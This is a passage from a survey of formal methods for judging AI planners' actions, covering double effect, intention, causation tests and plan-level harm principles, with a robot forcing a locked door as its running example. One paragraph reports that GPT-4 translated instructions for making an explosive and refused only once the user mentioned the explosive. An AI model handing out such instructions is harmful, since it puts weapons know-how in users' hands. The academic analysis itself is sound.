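The value of door=broken is −1, the same as the damaged frame's, and everything else is unchanged. The plan still has three steps and a final value of 4. But if we delete door:=broken, the door stays locked. The program skips enter and treat, which no longer apply, so the patient goes untreated. The damage has become a means, so both do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect forbid the rescue.

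| Clause of double effect | Pushing the man | Forcing the door, separate frame | Forcing the door, one variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No bad operator | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 2. Something good in the goal | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 3. Nothing bad in the goal | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 4. No harm as a means | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 5. Positive final value | Passes (4) | Passes (4) | Passes (4) |

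The encoding with separate variables may not be more faithful than the one-variable encoding. When somebody forces a locked door, it often opens because the bolt tears through the frame. To remove the damage but keep the door open, we have to imagine the bolt passing through solid wood. If the physical process determines whether the damage is a means or a side effect, the robot gets in by means of the damage, and the encoding with separate variables gives the wrong answer.

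Few defenders of double effect would forbid the rescue in that case. They would probably say that the ban on harmful means covers serious evils, such as killing or maiming, not damage to a door frame. The fourth clause cannot make this distinction because, like the Asimovian principle, it does not depend on how bad a harm is.

Dennis and Fisher (2024) ran into a very similar problem, which they describe in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*. They were testing double effect on a smart home that controlled the lights and could start an evacuation. In their example, a fire breaks out after dark, and the home should switch on the lights so that people can see their way out. They gave the lights being on a value of −1, because lights use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. But people could see only because the lights were on, and could leave only because they could see, so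 a harmful fact was a means to their safety. The program therefore classified the evacuation as impermissible.

Dennis and Fisher had not foreseen this, and those who wrote the original paper on the system could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making the use of electricity a separate consequence of the lights being on. Deleting it would then leave the lights on, just as deleting the damage to a separate frame leaves the door open. Dennis and Fisher use the case to show that approval of a model by the people affected is not enough, since many of them would have missed the problem too. The simplified model they print lists the lights among the intended consequences of switching them on, so the home would also break the rule against intending anything bad, a fault that the same repair removes.

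### The closeness problem

Philosophers had found a similar difficulty in double effect long before anyone programmed it. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967), Philippa Foot describes a party of cave explorers trapped behind a fat man who is stuck in the opening. The water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. They could blow him up and claim that they intended only to clear the opening and merely foresaw his death. Foot thought this claim was ridiculous, because blowing a man to pieces is too close to killing him for anyone to intend one and not the other. But a defender of double effect then has to explain how close is too close, and Foot doubted that this would be easy.

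Jonathan Bennett argued in *Morality and Consequences* (1981) that a terror bomber does not strictly need the civilians to be dead. The enemy only has to believe they are dead until the war is over, and the plan would work just as well if the civilians all came back to life afterwards. On this strict view of intention, even the terror bomber does not intend to kill anyone, and double effect forbids almost nothing.

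The means test takes Bennett's strict view whenever the modeller's variables allow it. In the bridge case, the value deadOnTrack combines the man's death with his position, so deleting it removes his body from the track as well. Suppose we use two variables instead, *place* (bridge, track) and *man* (alive, dead), and write:

- push = ⟨place=bridge, place:=track and man:=dead⟩

The event kills the five only if place=bridge. If we delete man:=dead, the man lands on the track alive, the trolley stops, and the five survive, so his death is now a side effect. If being on the track has value 0, the do-no-instrumental-harm principle permits pushing him.

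In a more realistic model, push would only move the man onto the track, and the trolley would kill him when it arrived. But his death would then be an effect of an exogenous event, and the definition deletes effects only from the operators in the agent's plan. The death therefore could not be deleted, so it could not count as a means to anything. Double effect would still forbid the push in both of these models, but only because the modellers assigned −1 to pushing.

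Warren Quinn drew the distinction differently in *Actions, Intentions, and Consequences: The Doctrine of Double Effect* (1989). He asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to achieve a purpose through their involvement, and whether this harms them. The agent need not intend the harm itself. Terror Bomber means to do something to the civilians and the explorers mean to do something to the fat man, so both cases meet this test however narrowly the intended effect is described. Strategic Bomber's case does not, because involving the children does not serve his purpose.

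Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, define a means in a way that resembles Quinn's proposal, although they do not present it as a solution to the closeness problem. Their program removes every statement that mentions the people or things involved in the harmful effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. In the bridge case, this removes the man, and without him nothing stops the trolley. The harm to him therefore counts as a means, whether or not his death has its own variable.

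However, this test wrongly counts some side effects as means. Suppose an ambulance scrapes a gatepost on the way to hospital. The scratch harms the ambulance, and the patient would never arrive without the ambulance, so the test counts the scratch as a means to the patient's treatment. The same would happen at the locked house if a modeller recorded the damage as a property of the door instead of the frame, because the robot cannot enter through a door that the program has removed. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say the definition is far from perfect and becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same object.

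### Adding beliefs, intentions and reasons

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord work in a logic called the deontic cognitive event calculus, which has separate symbols for what an agent knows, believes, desires and intends. For example, **I**(*a*, *t*, φ) means that agent *a* intends at time *t* that φ. An action satisfies their version of double effect if it is not forbidden, its net value exceeds a set threshold, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. They also want to require that the agent would rather not be in such a situation, but leave this for later because it is hard to formalise.

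They count only the value of what the action changes. This avoids a flaw in the fifth clause of the version for plans, which adds up the values of all the facts in the final state. If the model of the locked house also included a neighbour who had died the week before, at a value of −5, the total after the rescue would be −1 and the rescue would become impermissible.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's main argument for a separate symbol for intention concerns two self-driving cars. Each has to hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and does so whenever it can. On their view, only the other car complies with double effect, although the two have the same options and the same values for outcomes. They also argue that we can't infer intentions from values, because most people would value winning a million dollars without intending to win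 it.

In their simulations, though, the modellers supply the premises from which the program derives an intention. They state that the agent ought to save two people on the track, believes this, and knows it is in the situation where the duty applies. A rule of the calculus then derives the intention to save them from these statements. The program permits switching the trolley and forbids pushing the man. For STRIPS-type planners, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat the explicit goal as the intention. They also suggest a simpler means test, by which a fact is a means to a later effect if it is a precondition of an earlier step. This test gives the same two answers for the locked house, because entering requires door=broken in one encoding, while no step in the other requires a damaged frame.

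Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, state the conditions in terms of the agent's beliefs when it acts. The agent must believe that the action is not forbidden and will do enough good. They also allow an agent to use harm as a means if it knows that the harm will affect only itself, so self-sacrifice can be permissible. A robot that forces the door of number 41, believing that the patient is inside, could satisfy these conditions even if it never checked the address, because they do not require the belief to be reasonable.

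In other systems, the modeller states the agent's intentions. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) list the consequences that the agent intends by each action, and Dennis and Fisher's smart home uses a similar relation between actions and consequences. One HERA example closely resembles the lie to Frank. The list for lying includes the man's health but not his false belief, so the lie passes the clauses on intention. It fails the clause on means because he exercises only as a result of the false belief.

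In another example, the crew of a sinking boat can save three people by throwing the heaviest person overboard. In the model, he would drown with the others if the crew did nothing, so throwing him overboard does not count as a cause of his death, and double effect permits it. A list of intentions is easy to read and to correct, but the modeller who writes it has already decided what the agent intended, which a judge or jury would have to decide from evidence.

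Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, draw on Anscombe and Davidson to make reasons part of the action. They define an *action plan* as a conditional, C ⇒ A, in which the agent takes the conditions C as sufficient reason for doing A. Their example is a shopper who steals a watch because he would like a new one and can get away with it. In the case of the locked house, the rescuer's action plan would be "if someone inside needs urgent help and there is no other way in, force the door", while the thief's would be "if there is a necklace inside and nobody is looking, force the door". These are different action plans, although both use the same operator, forcing the door. A precondition, such as the door being locked, makes the action possible but does not give the agent a reason to do it.

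An agent could still make a bad policy look harmless by describing the reasons very narrowly, which was Anscombe's complaint about Kant's test. Hooker and Kim therefore require the reasons to be stated as generally as the agent's actual reasoning allows. Suppose an ambulance driver uses the siren to get to a meeting with his boss on time. He may say that his policy applies only to meetings with his boss, which are rare enough for him to get away with it even if every driver did the same. But if he would also use the siren when late to collect his children, his real reason is that he is in a hurry. If all ambulance drivers acted on that reason, the city would stop them. This is a good answer to Anscombe when we know what else the agent would do. Hooker and Kim leave it to people to identify the reasons, and regard the programmer, not the machine, as the agent whose reasons count.

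### Intention as what would change the choice

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) instead infer intentions from choices. Their starting idea is that someone intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had the action not affected it. Their model contains causally linked variables and the agent's probabilities and utilities. An agent who does *a* intends to affect a set of variables O if O is contained in some minimal set O′ such that, if the variables in O′ were fixed at the values they would have under *a*, some alternative to *a* would be at least as good for the agent. The agent intends a particular outcome for O if they intend to affect O, the outcome is possible, and no other possible values of those variables are better.

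The larger set O′ covers cases where someone has several reasons for acting. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He loses his motive only if both deaths are fixed, meaning they will happen whatever he does, so he intends both. If he cares only about killing Rufus, fixing Rufus's death is enough, and the minimality condition excludes Sibella's.

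Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found that their definition also depends on the choice of variables. In the *loop* version of the trolley problem, the side track leads back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him, whereas if one variable covers both, that person intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Whether the two events are close enough to be treated as one would then depend on how the agent thinks, although this seems to favour agents who can more easily imagine the man surviving.

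The definition's result also depends on which alternatives we compare with the action. In the house example with one variable for the door, and with the moral values as the robot's utilities, the rescue is worth 4. If the alternative is to enter and treat the patient without forcing the door, fixing door=broken makes that alternative worth 4 as well, so the robot intends to break the door. If the only alternative is to do nothing, fixing door=broken still leaves the patient untreated, which is worth −6, so the robot does not intend to break the door. With a separate variable for the frame, the robot does not intend the damage under either comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deliberately let the set of alternatives vary, because what we say about people's intentions often depends on what we expected them to do.

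*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this definition and applies it to machine learning. By its definition, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good with that outcome guaranteed. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. So he intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

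Ward and colleagues also correct a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. For example, a recommendation program is rewarded for the time a user spends watching, and its best possible outcome is that the user falls asleep with the video running. The program cannot influence whether the user falls asleep, yet the earlier definition implies that it intends the user to watch only in that case. Under the new definition, an agent can intentionally cause only what it believes it can affect.

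Their definition has a behavioural version, which does not require access to the agent's beliefs or utilities. An observer fixes an outcome in advance and sees whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, one trained agent kept running to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so it did not intend to get the coin. Ward and colleagues tried the same method on the language model GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and the model told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that it had intended to get him to seek help.

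In a harder case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied simply, the test would imply that the model had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the text was about until the user mentioned the explosive, or that the mention may have made it weigh harmlessness more heavily. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of intention unless the observer knows that the intervention changed only one thing.

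A planner is easier to test this way, because we can change the initial state and run it again. The planner leaves out force-door if the door is already broken, but keeps it if the frame is already damaged and the door is still locked. These results match those of the means test, and they depend on the encoding in the same way.

Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent, which requires the agent to want the outcome. The law also recognises *oblique* intent, which covers effects the agent did not want but knew were almost certain. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) illustrates this with a hunter who shoots at a deer knowing he is also likely to hit King William II. It applies the idea to the designers of companion chatbots, who may want only to provide an artificial friend but can foresee that users will spend long periods on the platform. This standard would not work for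 judging plans by double effect, because the planner treats every effect as certain. The robot would obliquely intend all the harm its plan causes, and no harm could count as an unintended side effect.

Other recent work looks for intention in the goals designers give a system. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats an agent's intention as the state of the world it plans towards, which is the goal in a planning task. This intention is easy to find in programs that store their intentions explicitly, but harder to find in learned systems that plan only implicitly. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts use a system's objective function as evidence of purpose, much as they infer a company's intent from its policies. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but assesses intent at the level of design, by whether a certain outcome was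 the reason for the system's architecture.

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) examines whether an agent must plan in order to intend an outcome. It uses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, by which people intend an outcome if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A program trained by reward might meet this definition without planning, though the paper notes that its learned habits may not count as beliefs. A planner does plan, but whether it intends the outcome is also open to doubt, because someone else chose its goal.

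### Side effects that people call intentional

All these definitions treat good and bad side effects alike. Joshua Knobe tested whether ordinary people do the same in *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003). He gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits. In one story it will also harm the environment, and in the other it will help the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead, with the predicted results.

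Of those who read about the harm, 82% said that the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, while 23% of those who read about the benefit said that he had helped it intentionally. In a second experiment, with 42 people, a lieutenant orders his soldiers to the top of a hill without caring that this will move them into the line of fire in one version, or out of it in the other. Here 77% called the bad effect intentional and 30% called the good effect intentional. On a scale from 0 to 6, participants in the two experiments gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame when the effect was bad and 1.4 for praise when it was good.

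We can write the chairman's decision as an operator with two effects, higher profits and a changed environment, and make higher profits the goal. Deleting the change to the environment does not affect the profits, so it is a side effect in both stories. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because the chairman would have started the programme even if the environment had been certain to change anyway. Hooker and Kim would not count the change as intended either, because the environment is not among his reasons. All three methods treat the two stories alike, so none can reproduce the difference between 82% and 23%.

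A defender of the definitions could reply that Knobe asked the wrong question for this purpose. Bratman had already argued that people can do something intentionally without intending it, partly because we use the word "intentionally" to hold them responsible. Ward and colleagues also say they are defining the intention with which an agent acts, not intentional action. Knobe's later work supports this reply, since people were much less willing to say that harming the environment was the chairman's intention. Anscombe's pumper, who wants only his wages, may be a similar case.

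The reply protects the definitions but makes their results harder to explain. A program may report, correctly by its own definition, that the robot damaged the frame only as a side effect. The owner of the house could reasonably answer that the robot knew it would splinter the frame and forced the door anyway, which in ordinary English is close to damaging the frame on purpose. If forcing the door had freed a stiff hinge instead, Knobe's results suggest that she would be much less likely to say the robot had repaired the hinge intentionally.

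## Judging a whole plan

The trolley cases concern a single decision, whereas a planner returns a sequence that may run to hundreds of steps. The simplest way to judge such a sequence is to judge each step and forbid the plan if any step fails. The deontological test does this using numbers supplied by the modeller. The method works badly for principles about harm, because the harm that a step does often depends on the other steps.

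### Why single steps mislead

A planner that judged each step separately would stop the rescue at the locked door. Some programs do work this way. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) gives each agent a list of values, such as privacy, with a threshold for each. A fact is acceptable to the agent if it does not fall below any of these thresholds, and the planner may use only operators that add acceptable facts. If the robot's values ruled out a damaged frame, it could not force the door, however much it valued the patient's recovery. Wyner and colleagues leave for later work whether the values an agent hopes to realise can justify a step that conflicts with them.

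Judging single steps can also be too lenient. Suppose the robot has treated the patient and wants to keep her warm. It shuts the window and lights an old gas heater:

- shut-window = ⟨window=open, window:=shut⟩
- light-heater = ⟨heater=off, heater:=lit⟩
- fumes = an exogenous event after the last step, with the effect air:=poisoned if window=shut and heater=lit

Neither operator has poisoned air among its effects, and either would be harmless without the other. A program that looked ahead from each step to the events that follow would flag lighting the heater as harmful, because the window is already shut. But if the robot had lit the heater first, the program would flag shutting the window instead. The order of the steps is a poor reason to call only one of them harmful.

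### Leaving out sets of steps

The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues avoids this problem by testing combinations of steps. It requires that no harm remaining at the end depend on anything the agent did. Formally, a plan π with final state sₙ is permissible if and only if every fact *f* that holds in sₙ and has u(*f*) < 0 also holds at the end of every plan π′ obtained by replacing some subset of the operators in π with ε. The plan with the heater fails because the air stays clean if the robot leaves out either step.

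Leaving out one step at a time would not be enough. If the robot lights two heaters, each of which could poison the air alone, removing one makes no difference, so the program has to remove both. Comparing the whole plan with doing nothing would catch this case but miss another, which Lindner and colleagues describe in general terms. Suppose gas is leaking when the robot arrives. The robot turns it off at the main and later turns it on again to boil some water. The gas ends up leaking, as it would have if the robot had done nothing, but it would not be leaking if the robot had left out only the step of turning it back on. The program therefore has to check every subset of the steps, and a plan with *n* steps has 2ⁿ subsets.

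The three-step plan for the locked house has eight subsets. The frame ends up damaged in the four that include force-door and intact in the other four, so do-no-harm forbids the rescue. The benefit to the patient doesn't count, because the principle doesn't weigh harms against benefits. If the modeller replaces force-door and enter with break-in, there are only four subsets, and the frame is damaged in the two that include break-in, so the verdict is the same. Splitting force-door into inserting a crowbar and pulling on it would not change the verdict either, since the frame stays intact if the robot doesn't pull. In this example, do-no-harm passes the invariance test that the deontological principle failed.

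Merging two steps into one can change the verdict of do-no-harm, because the program can no longer leave out one step and keep the other. Suppose the fire brigade is on its way and will break the door down at time point 6 if it is still locked. The robot cancels the call, forces the door, enters and treats the patient. If we leave out only force-door, the call is still cancelled and nobody breaks the door frame, so do-no-harm forbids the plan. Now let a single operator, *take-over*, both cancel the call and force the door. If we leave it out, the fire brigade breaks the frame instead of the robot. The damage occurs either way, so the principle permits the plan, although the robot's conduct is the same as before.

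### Harm that the agent repairs

Do-no-harm counts only harms that remain in the final state, so it permits the plan if the robot mends the frame after treating the patient. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) had already proposed a way to treat repairable and irreparable harm differently. They worried about machines that follow orders too literally. A construction robot might fill a pothole as instructed but leave its steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway, and a software agent asked to free disk space might delete irreplaceable files.

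They introduce two constraints for a condition C that holds at the start. *Dont-disturb*(C) requires C to hold after every step and overrides the user's orders. *Restore*(C) requires only that C hold at the end, and the user's orders override it. A user might apply *dont-disturb* to files without a backup and *restore* to open drawers.

When an operator threatens a *dont-disturb* constraint, the planner first looks for a way to use it without violating the constraint. For example, if the constraint protects files without a backup, the agent can copy a file to tape and then delete it. If there is no such way, the planner rejects the operator. For *restore*, the planner first finds a plan that reaches the goal, then adds clean-up goals and drops any it cannot achieve.

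The table applies these rules to the locked house, with constraints that protect the frame and the air.

| Conduct | Do-no-harm for plans | *dont-disturb* | *restore* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces the door and treats the patient, but has no means of mending the frame | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Forces the door, treats the patient and mends the frame | Permits | Forbids | Allows |
| Turns off the leaking gas and later turns it on again | Forbids | Allows | Allows |

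For a door frame, *restore* seems the best of these rules, since it lets the robot break the frame if necessary but makes it mend the frame if possible. It would be a poor rule for injuries, because a robot that breaks someone's arm and then sets it has restored the arm, but the person has still been in pain for weeks. A lasting record of the injury would solve this for do-no-harm, but in both systems the modeller has to decide which harms a repair can cancel.

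The last row differs because Weld and Etzioni do not hold the agent responsible for anything that was already wrong at the start. This is reasonable for a robot that should not have to fix problems others caused. It also ensures that the constraints never conflict, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. But it allows the robot to undo the good it did with the gas.

### Harm with more than one cause

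Weld and Etzioni assume that the agent is the only source of change. When other people and events can also cause harm, removing the agent's steps from the plan may not reveal who caused it. If the fire brigade was going to break the door down anyway, the frame ends up damaged with or without force-door, so do-no-harm permits the robot to force the door, even though anyone who asked who broke the frame would expect to hear that the robot did.

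Lawyers call this way of identifying causes the *but-for test*, because an act counts as a cause only if the injury would not have occurred but for that act. By the same reasoning, HERA did not count throwing a man off a sinking boat as a cause of his death. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) argues that machine ethics needs a better test.

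They also reject two shortcuts that avoid the question of causation. One is to write a death directly into the effects of pulling the lever, as in the simpler encoding of the trolley problem. They object that only the formalisation then makes pulling a lever resemble shooting someone. The other is to compare the initial and final states and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shot one of the people on the track before the trolley turned, this method would attribute that death to the bystander at the lever.

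Their alternative is the *NESS test* ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which the legal scholar Richard Wright introduced in the 1980s. A condition is a cause of a result if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the result, and if the set would not have been sufficient without it.

Their main example is a village that takes its drinking water from a river below a lake. A factory that makes loudspeakers discharges waste into the lake. So does a factory that makes life-saving medicines, because the plant that normally treats its waste has broken down. Either discharge alone would make the water unusable. Both factories start production at the same moment, and the village loses its water. By the but-for test, neither factory caused the loss, because the other's waste would still have made the water unusable.

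In the formal model, which treats the discharge and the failure of the waterworks as exogenous events, the program works backwards from the harm:

1. The village has no water because the waterworks failed.
2. The waterworks failed because pollution in the lake had passed a threshold, and the discharge of waste brought this about.
3. The discharge occurs if there is loudspeaker waste, or if there is medicine waste and the treatment plant is broken. Both conditions held.
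4. Production of loudspeakers is necessary to the first of these conditions, and production of medicines to the second, together with the broken plant. Both factories therefore caused the harm.

If the loudspeaker factory had started several hours earlier, it would have been the only cause, because the pollution would have passed the threshold before the medicine waste arrived.

If a single robot ran both factories, the do-no-harm principle would also give the right answer, since the program could leave out both steps together. The principle fails when the second sufficient cause lies outside the agent's own plan. In the fire brigade example, the NESS test counts the robot as the cause of the damage, because the robot's step damaged the frame and the other event that might have damaged it never occurred. This holds whether cancelling the call and forcing the door are two operators or one.

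Sarmiento and colleagues count only actual effects, meaning facts that were not already true. Pressing a switch, for example, does not turn on a light that is already on. By this definition, the modified operator *refrain* for the trolley problem causes nothing. It lists the coming death of the five among its effects, but the five were already going to die. A modeller can therefore no longer make inaction a cause by adding such an effect, and someone who thinks that inaction can be a cause will see this as a drawback.

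The best-known rival definition, which Joseph Halpern developed with Judea Pearl, applies the but-for test while holding certain other events fixed. If we imagine that there is no medicine waste, the village's loss of water depends on the loudspeaker factory. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this may require us to imagine situations that break the model's own laws, and that people disagree about which events we may hold fixed. They want the search for causes to be purely factual. Following Wright, they leave open whether someone who caused a harm is also responsible for it. The medicine factory, for example, may be excused because its medicines save lives, but it is still a cause of the harm.

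### How hard the checks are

Lindner and colleagues prove how much computation each of their principles may require when a program checks a finished plan.

| Principle | Complexity | What the program has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Polynomial time | Look up one number for each step |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | Show that leaving out steps never removes a final harm |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | Show that deleting harmful effects never defeats the goal |
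| Double effect | co-NP-complete | The same, with four quick checks |
| Utilitarianism | PSPACE-complete | Show that no better state is reachable |
| Asimovian principle | PSPACE-complete | Show that no other plan avoids any of the final harms |

Whenever the answer to a problem in co-NP is "no", there is short evidence for it. For do-no-harm, this evidence consists of a harm and a set of steps without which the harm would not have occurred. Problems in PSPACE need only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time. "Complete" means a problem is among the hardest in its class.

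The proofs help explain the difficulty. For do-no-harm, Lindner and colleagues start from the standard logic puzzle of finding values for true-or-false variables that satisfy a formula. They construct a plan with one step for each variable. Keeping a step makes its variable true, leaving it out makes the variable false, and the harm disappears only if the formula is true. A program that could always check such plans quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

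The proof for utilitarianism adds two good facts, each worth 1, to any planning task. One can always be achieved in a single step, the other only after the agent has reached the original goal. The one-step plan is impermissible exactly when the original task has a solution, so checking the utilitarian principle is as hard as planning.

A plan with 30 steps has about a billion subsets, which a program testing a million per second could check in 18 minutes. With 50 steps, it would need about 36 years. These figures apply only if the program tries every subset. At the locked house, only force-door affects the frame, so a program could examine only that step. The theorems concern the worst case, so we can't rely on such shortcuts for every plan.

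They also affect how easily a person can check a verdict. If a program rejects the rescue under do-no-harm, the reason is that the frame would be intact had the robot not forced the door, and anyone can confirm this by following the plan without that step. If it rejects a plan on utilitarian grounds, the evidence is a better plan, which may be extremely long. If the program runs out of time before finding an objection, it has not shown that the plan is permissible.

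### Valuing states and leaving operators unvalued

To avoid the problems caused by putting numbers on operators, some researchers value only the states that a plan brings about. The utilitarian principle is the simplest example. It permits a plan if and only if u(sₙ) ≥ u(s′) for every state s′ that the agent could reach. At the locked house, no reachable state is worth more than the 4 that the rescue achieves, so the robot must go in, whether the encoding has break-in or the two smaller operators. But the verdict depends on which alternatives the modeller includes. If the modeller adds an operator for using the spare key under the mat, the robot can reach a state worth 5, and forcing the door becomes impermissible even though it saves the patient.

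Limarga, Song and colleagues, in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, study five principles that consider only final states. All five satisfy *consequential equivalence*, meaning that two plans with the same final state receive the same verdict. Merging or splitting operators therefore cannot change the verdict as long as the same final states remain available. But if lying to Frank and begging him lead to the same final state, they also receive the same verdict.

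One of the five, No New Harm, is more lenient than the do-no-harm principle for plans because it permits a harm that every plan for reaching the goal would cause. It would permit the robot to damage the frame if every plan for treating the patient did so. However, only utilitarianism is certain to permit at least one of the available plans. In an example about a burning building, Limarga and colleagues find that their strictest principle about harm permits no plan if the safety of the employees and damage to the building are ranked as equally important.

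Judging a plan by its final state also works poorly for trespass. If the robot leaves the house after treating the patient, the final state doesn't show that it was ever inside without consent. Even if the robot stays, the program can't represent what is wrong. It only adds up a number for each fact, so being inside counts the same with or without consent. The modeller could add a special fact for intrusion, or use a language that can describe combinations of facts and the order in which they occur.

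Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, take the second approach. They write values as formulas of linear temporal logic and evaluate them over the plan's *history*, the whole series of states from start to finish. G φ means that φ holds in every state from now on, F φ that it holds in some present or later state, and φ U ψ that φ holds until ψ does. "Never inside without consent" becomes:

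G ¬(at=inside ∧ consent=no)

The rescue violates this value even if the robot leaves afterwards. A formula can also require the robot to mend whatever it breaks, or to stay outside until it has rung the bell.

With such formulas, we can say that breaking in is wrong even though neither forcing a door nor entering a house is wrong in itself. The formula G ¬(frame=damaged ∧ at=inside ∧ consent=no) allows the robot to force the jammed door for its owner and to follow her through an open door, but it rules out the plan for the locked house, whichever set of operators we use. No assignment of numbers to the operators could produce all of these results.

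Grandi and colleagues rank values by priority. The planner compares two plans on the most important values first and considers lower ones only if the plans satisfy the same values above them. The ranking also includes the agent's own goals, and their position determines how readily the agent will sacrifice a value to reach a goal. The rescue is better than waiting if treating the patient ranks above staying out, and worse if the order is reversed. Comparing two plans takes only polynomial time, and the program can list the values that decided the comparison. Deciding whether a better plan exists is again PSPACE-complete.

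The paper's example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which annoys people and is dangerous near the operating theatre. Its top value is never to be dangerous, and its second is never to be annoying. Normally it asks the person to move. For an urgent delivery, its operators can raise its goals above the second value, and it then sounds the horn, except near the theatre.

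The model includes the facts *delayed*, *annoyed* and *dangerous* to record what the robot has done. *Annoyed* becomes true whenever the robot sounds the horn, whether or not anyone hears it. Forbidding this fact is therefore much like giving the horn a negative number. If another modeller added a siren and forgot to include *annoyed* among its effects, the robot could use the siren freely. Still, such facts have one advantage over numbers on operators, since they carry over automatically when a tool merges two operators by combining their effects.

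Formulas about states also leave out who did something and why. Suppose a burglar broke the frame an hour before the robot arrived, and the robot walks in. The formula against breaking in gives the same result as if the robot had forced the door itself. It also treats a thief and a rescuer alike. It can mention consent only if the encoding includes it. A third value for consent, *unasked*, would let the modeller forbid entry only after a refusal, but the modeller has to think of adding it.

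*Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* restores part of what is missing by letting formulas name an agent and an operator: do(*i*, *a*) means that agent *i* performs *a*. In its main example, a childcare robot shares toys between two children and has three values, in order of priority: each child should have a toy, nobody should take a toy from someone else, and both children should have the same number of toys. The second value forbids any agent *i* from performing an operator that moves a toy from another agent *j*. If there is only one toy, the robot gives it to one of the children. If equality came first, it would keep the toy for itself.

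A rule that names operators also depends, again, on how the modeller divides up conduct. For example, a ban on do(robot, force-door) does not apply to a robot that uses the operator break-in.

The paper also defines two kinds of blameworthiness that depend on what other agents might do. An agent is *actively* blameworthy for violating a value if its plan guarantees the violation, although some other course of events would have satisfied the value. It is *passively* blameworthy if its plan allows a violation that another plan would have prevented. If a neighbour with a key might come to the locked house, a robot that stays outside is passively but not actively blameworthy for the patient's lack of treatment. The distinction matches the one in stit logic between refraining from helping her and seeing to it that she goes untreated. Checking either kind of blame is PSPACE-complete.

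### Uncertain outcomes and several moral theories

All these methods assume that each operator has a predictable effect. Kolker and colleagues drop this assumption in a case about Hal, who has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla. Their planner produces a *policy*, which specifies what to do in each state at each time. An agent following a policy, unlike one following a fixed sequence, can wait for help and act if none arrives.

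In the simplest version, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, so he has a 16% chance of surviving if he waits. If he takes Carla's insulin, there is a 60% chance that both survive, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, taking the insulin has an expected value of −5 and waiting has an expected value of −8.4.

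A theory that forbids any chance of breaking the law cannot use these numbers. It depends only on whether a policy could lead to a violation, so a tiny probability counts as much as certainty. Kolker and colleagues therefore give each theory its own way to represent what matters, to determine this for a transition, and to combine it with probabilities. The user may rank the theories, with ties allowed.

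When theories of equal rank disagree about which policy to choose, the planner uses *hypothetical retrospection*, a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson that evaluates a decision by looking back on it from each possible outcome. An outcome raises an objection to a policy if, according to one of the theories, another policy could have led to a better outcome and had better prospects when the agent decided. Bad luck alone is therefore not an objection. For each policy, the planner adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that raise objections, counting each outcome once per objection, and it chooses the policy with the lowest total.

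In a more detailed version of the case, with Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the best policy was for Hal to take the insulin, with a total of 0.109. Adding the absolute ban on stealing raised the total to 0.237 but didn't change the choice. When Carla's welfare ranked above Hal's, he had to wait at home. Each run took less than a tenth of a second, but the model was small, with 286 combinations of state and time. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially, so Kolker and colleagues recommend the method for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

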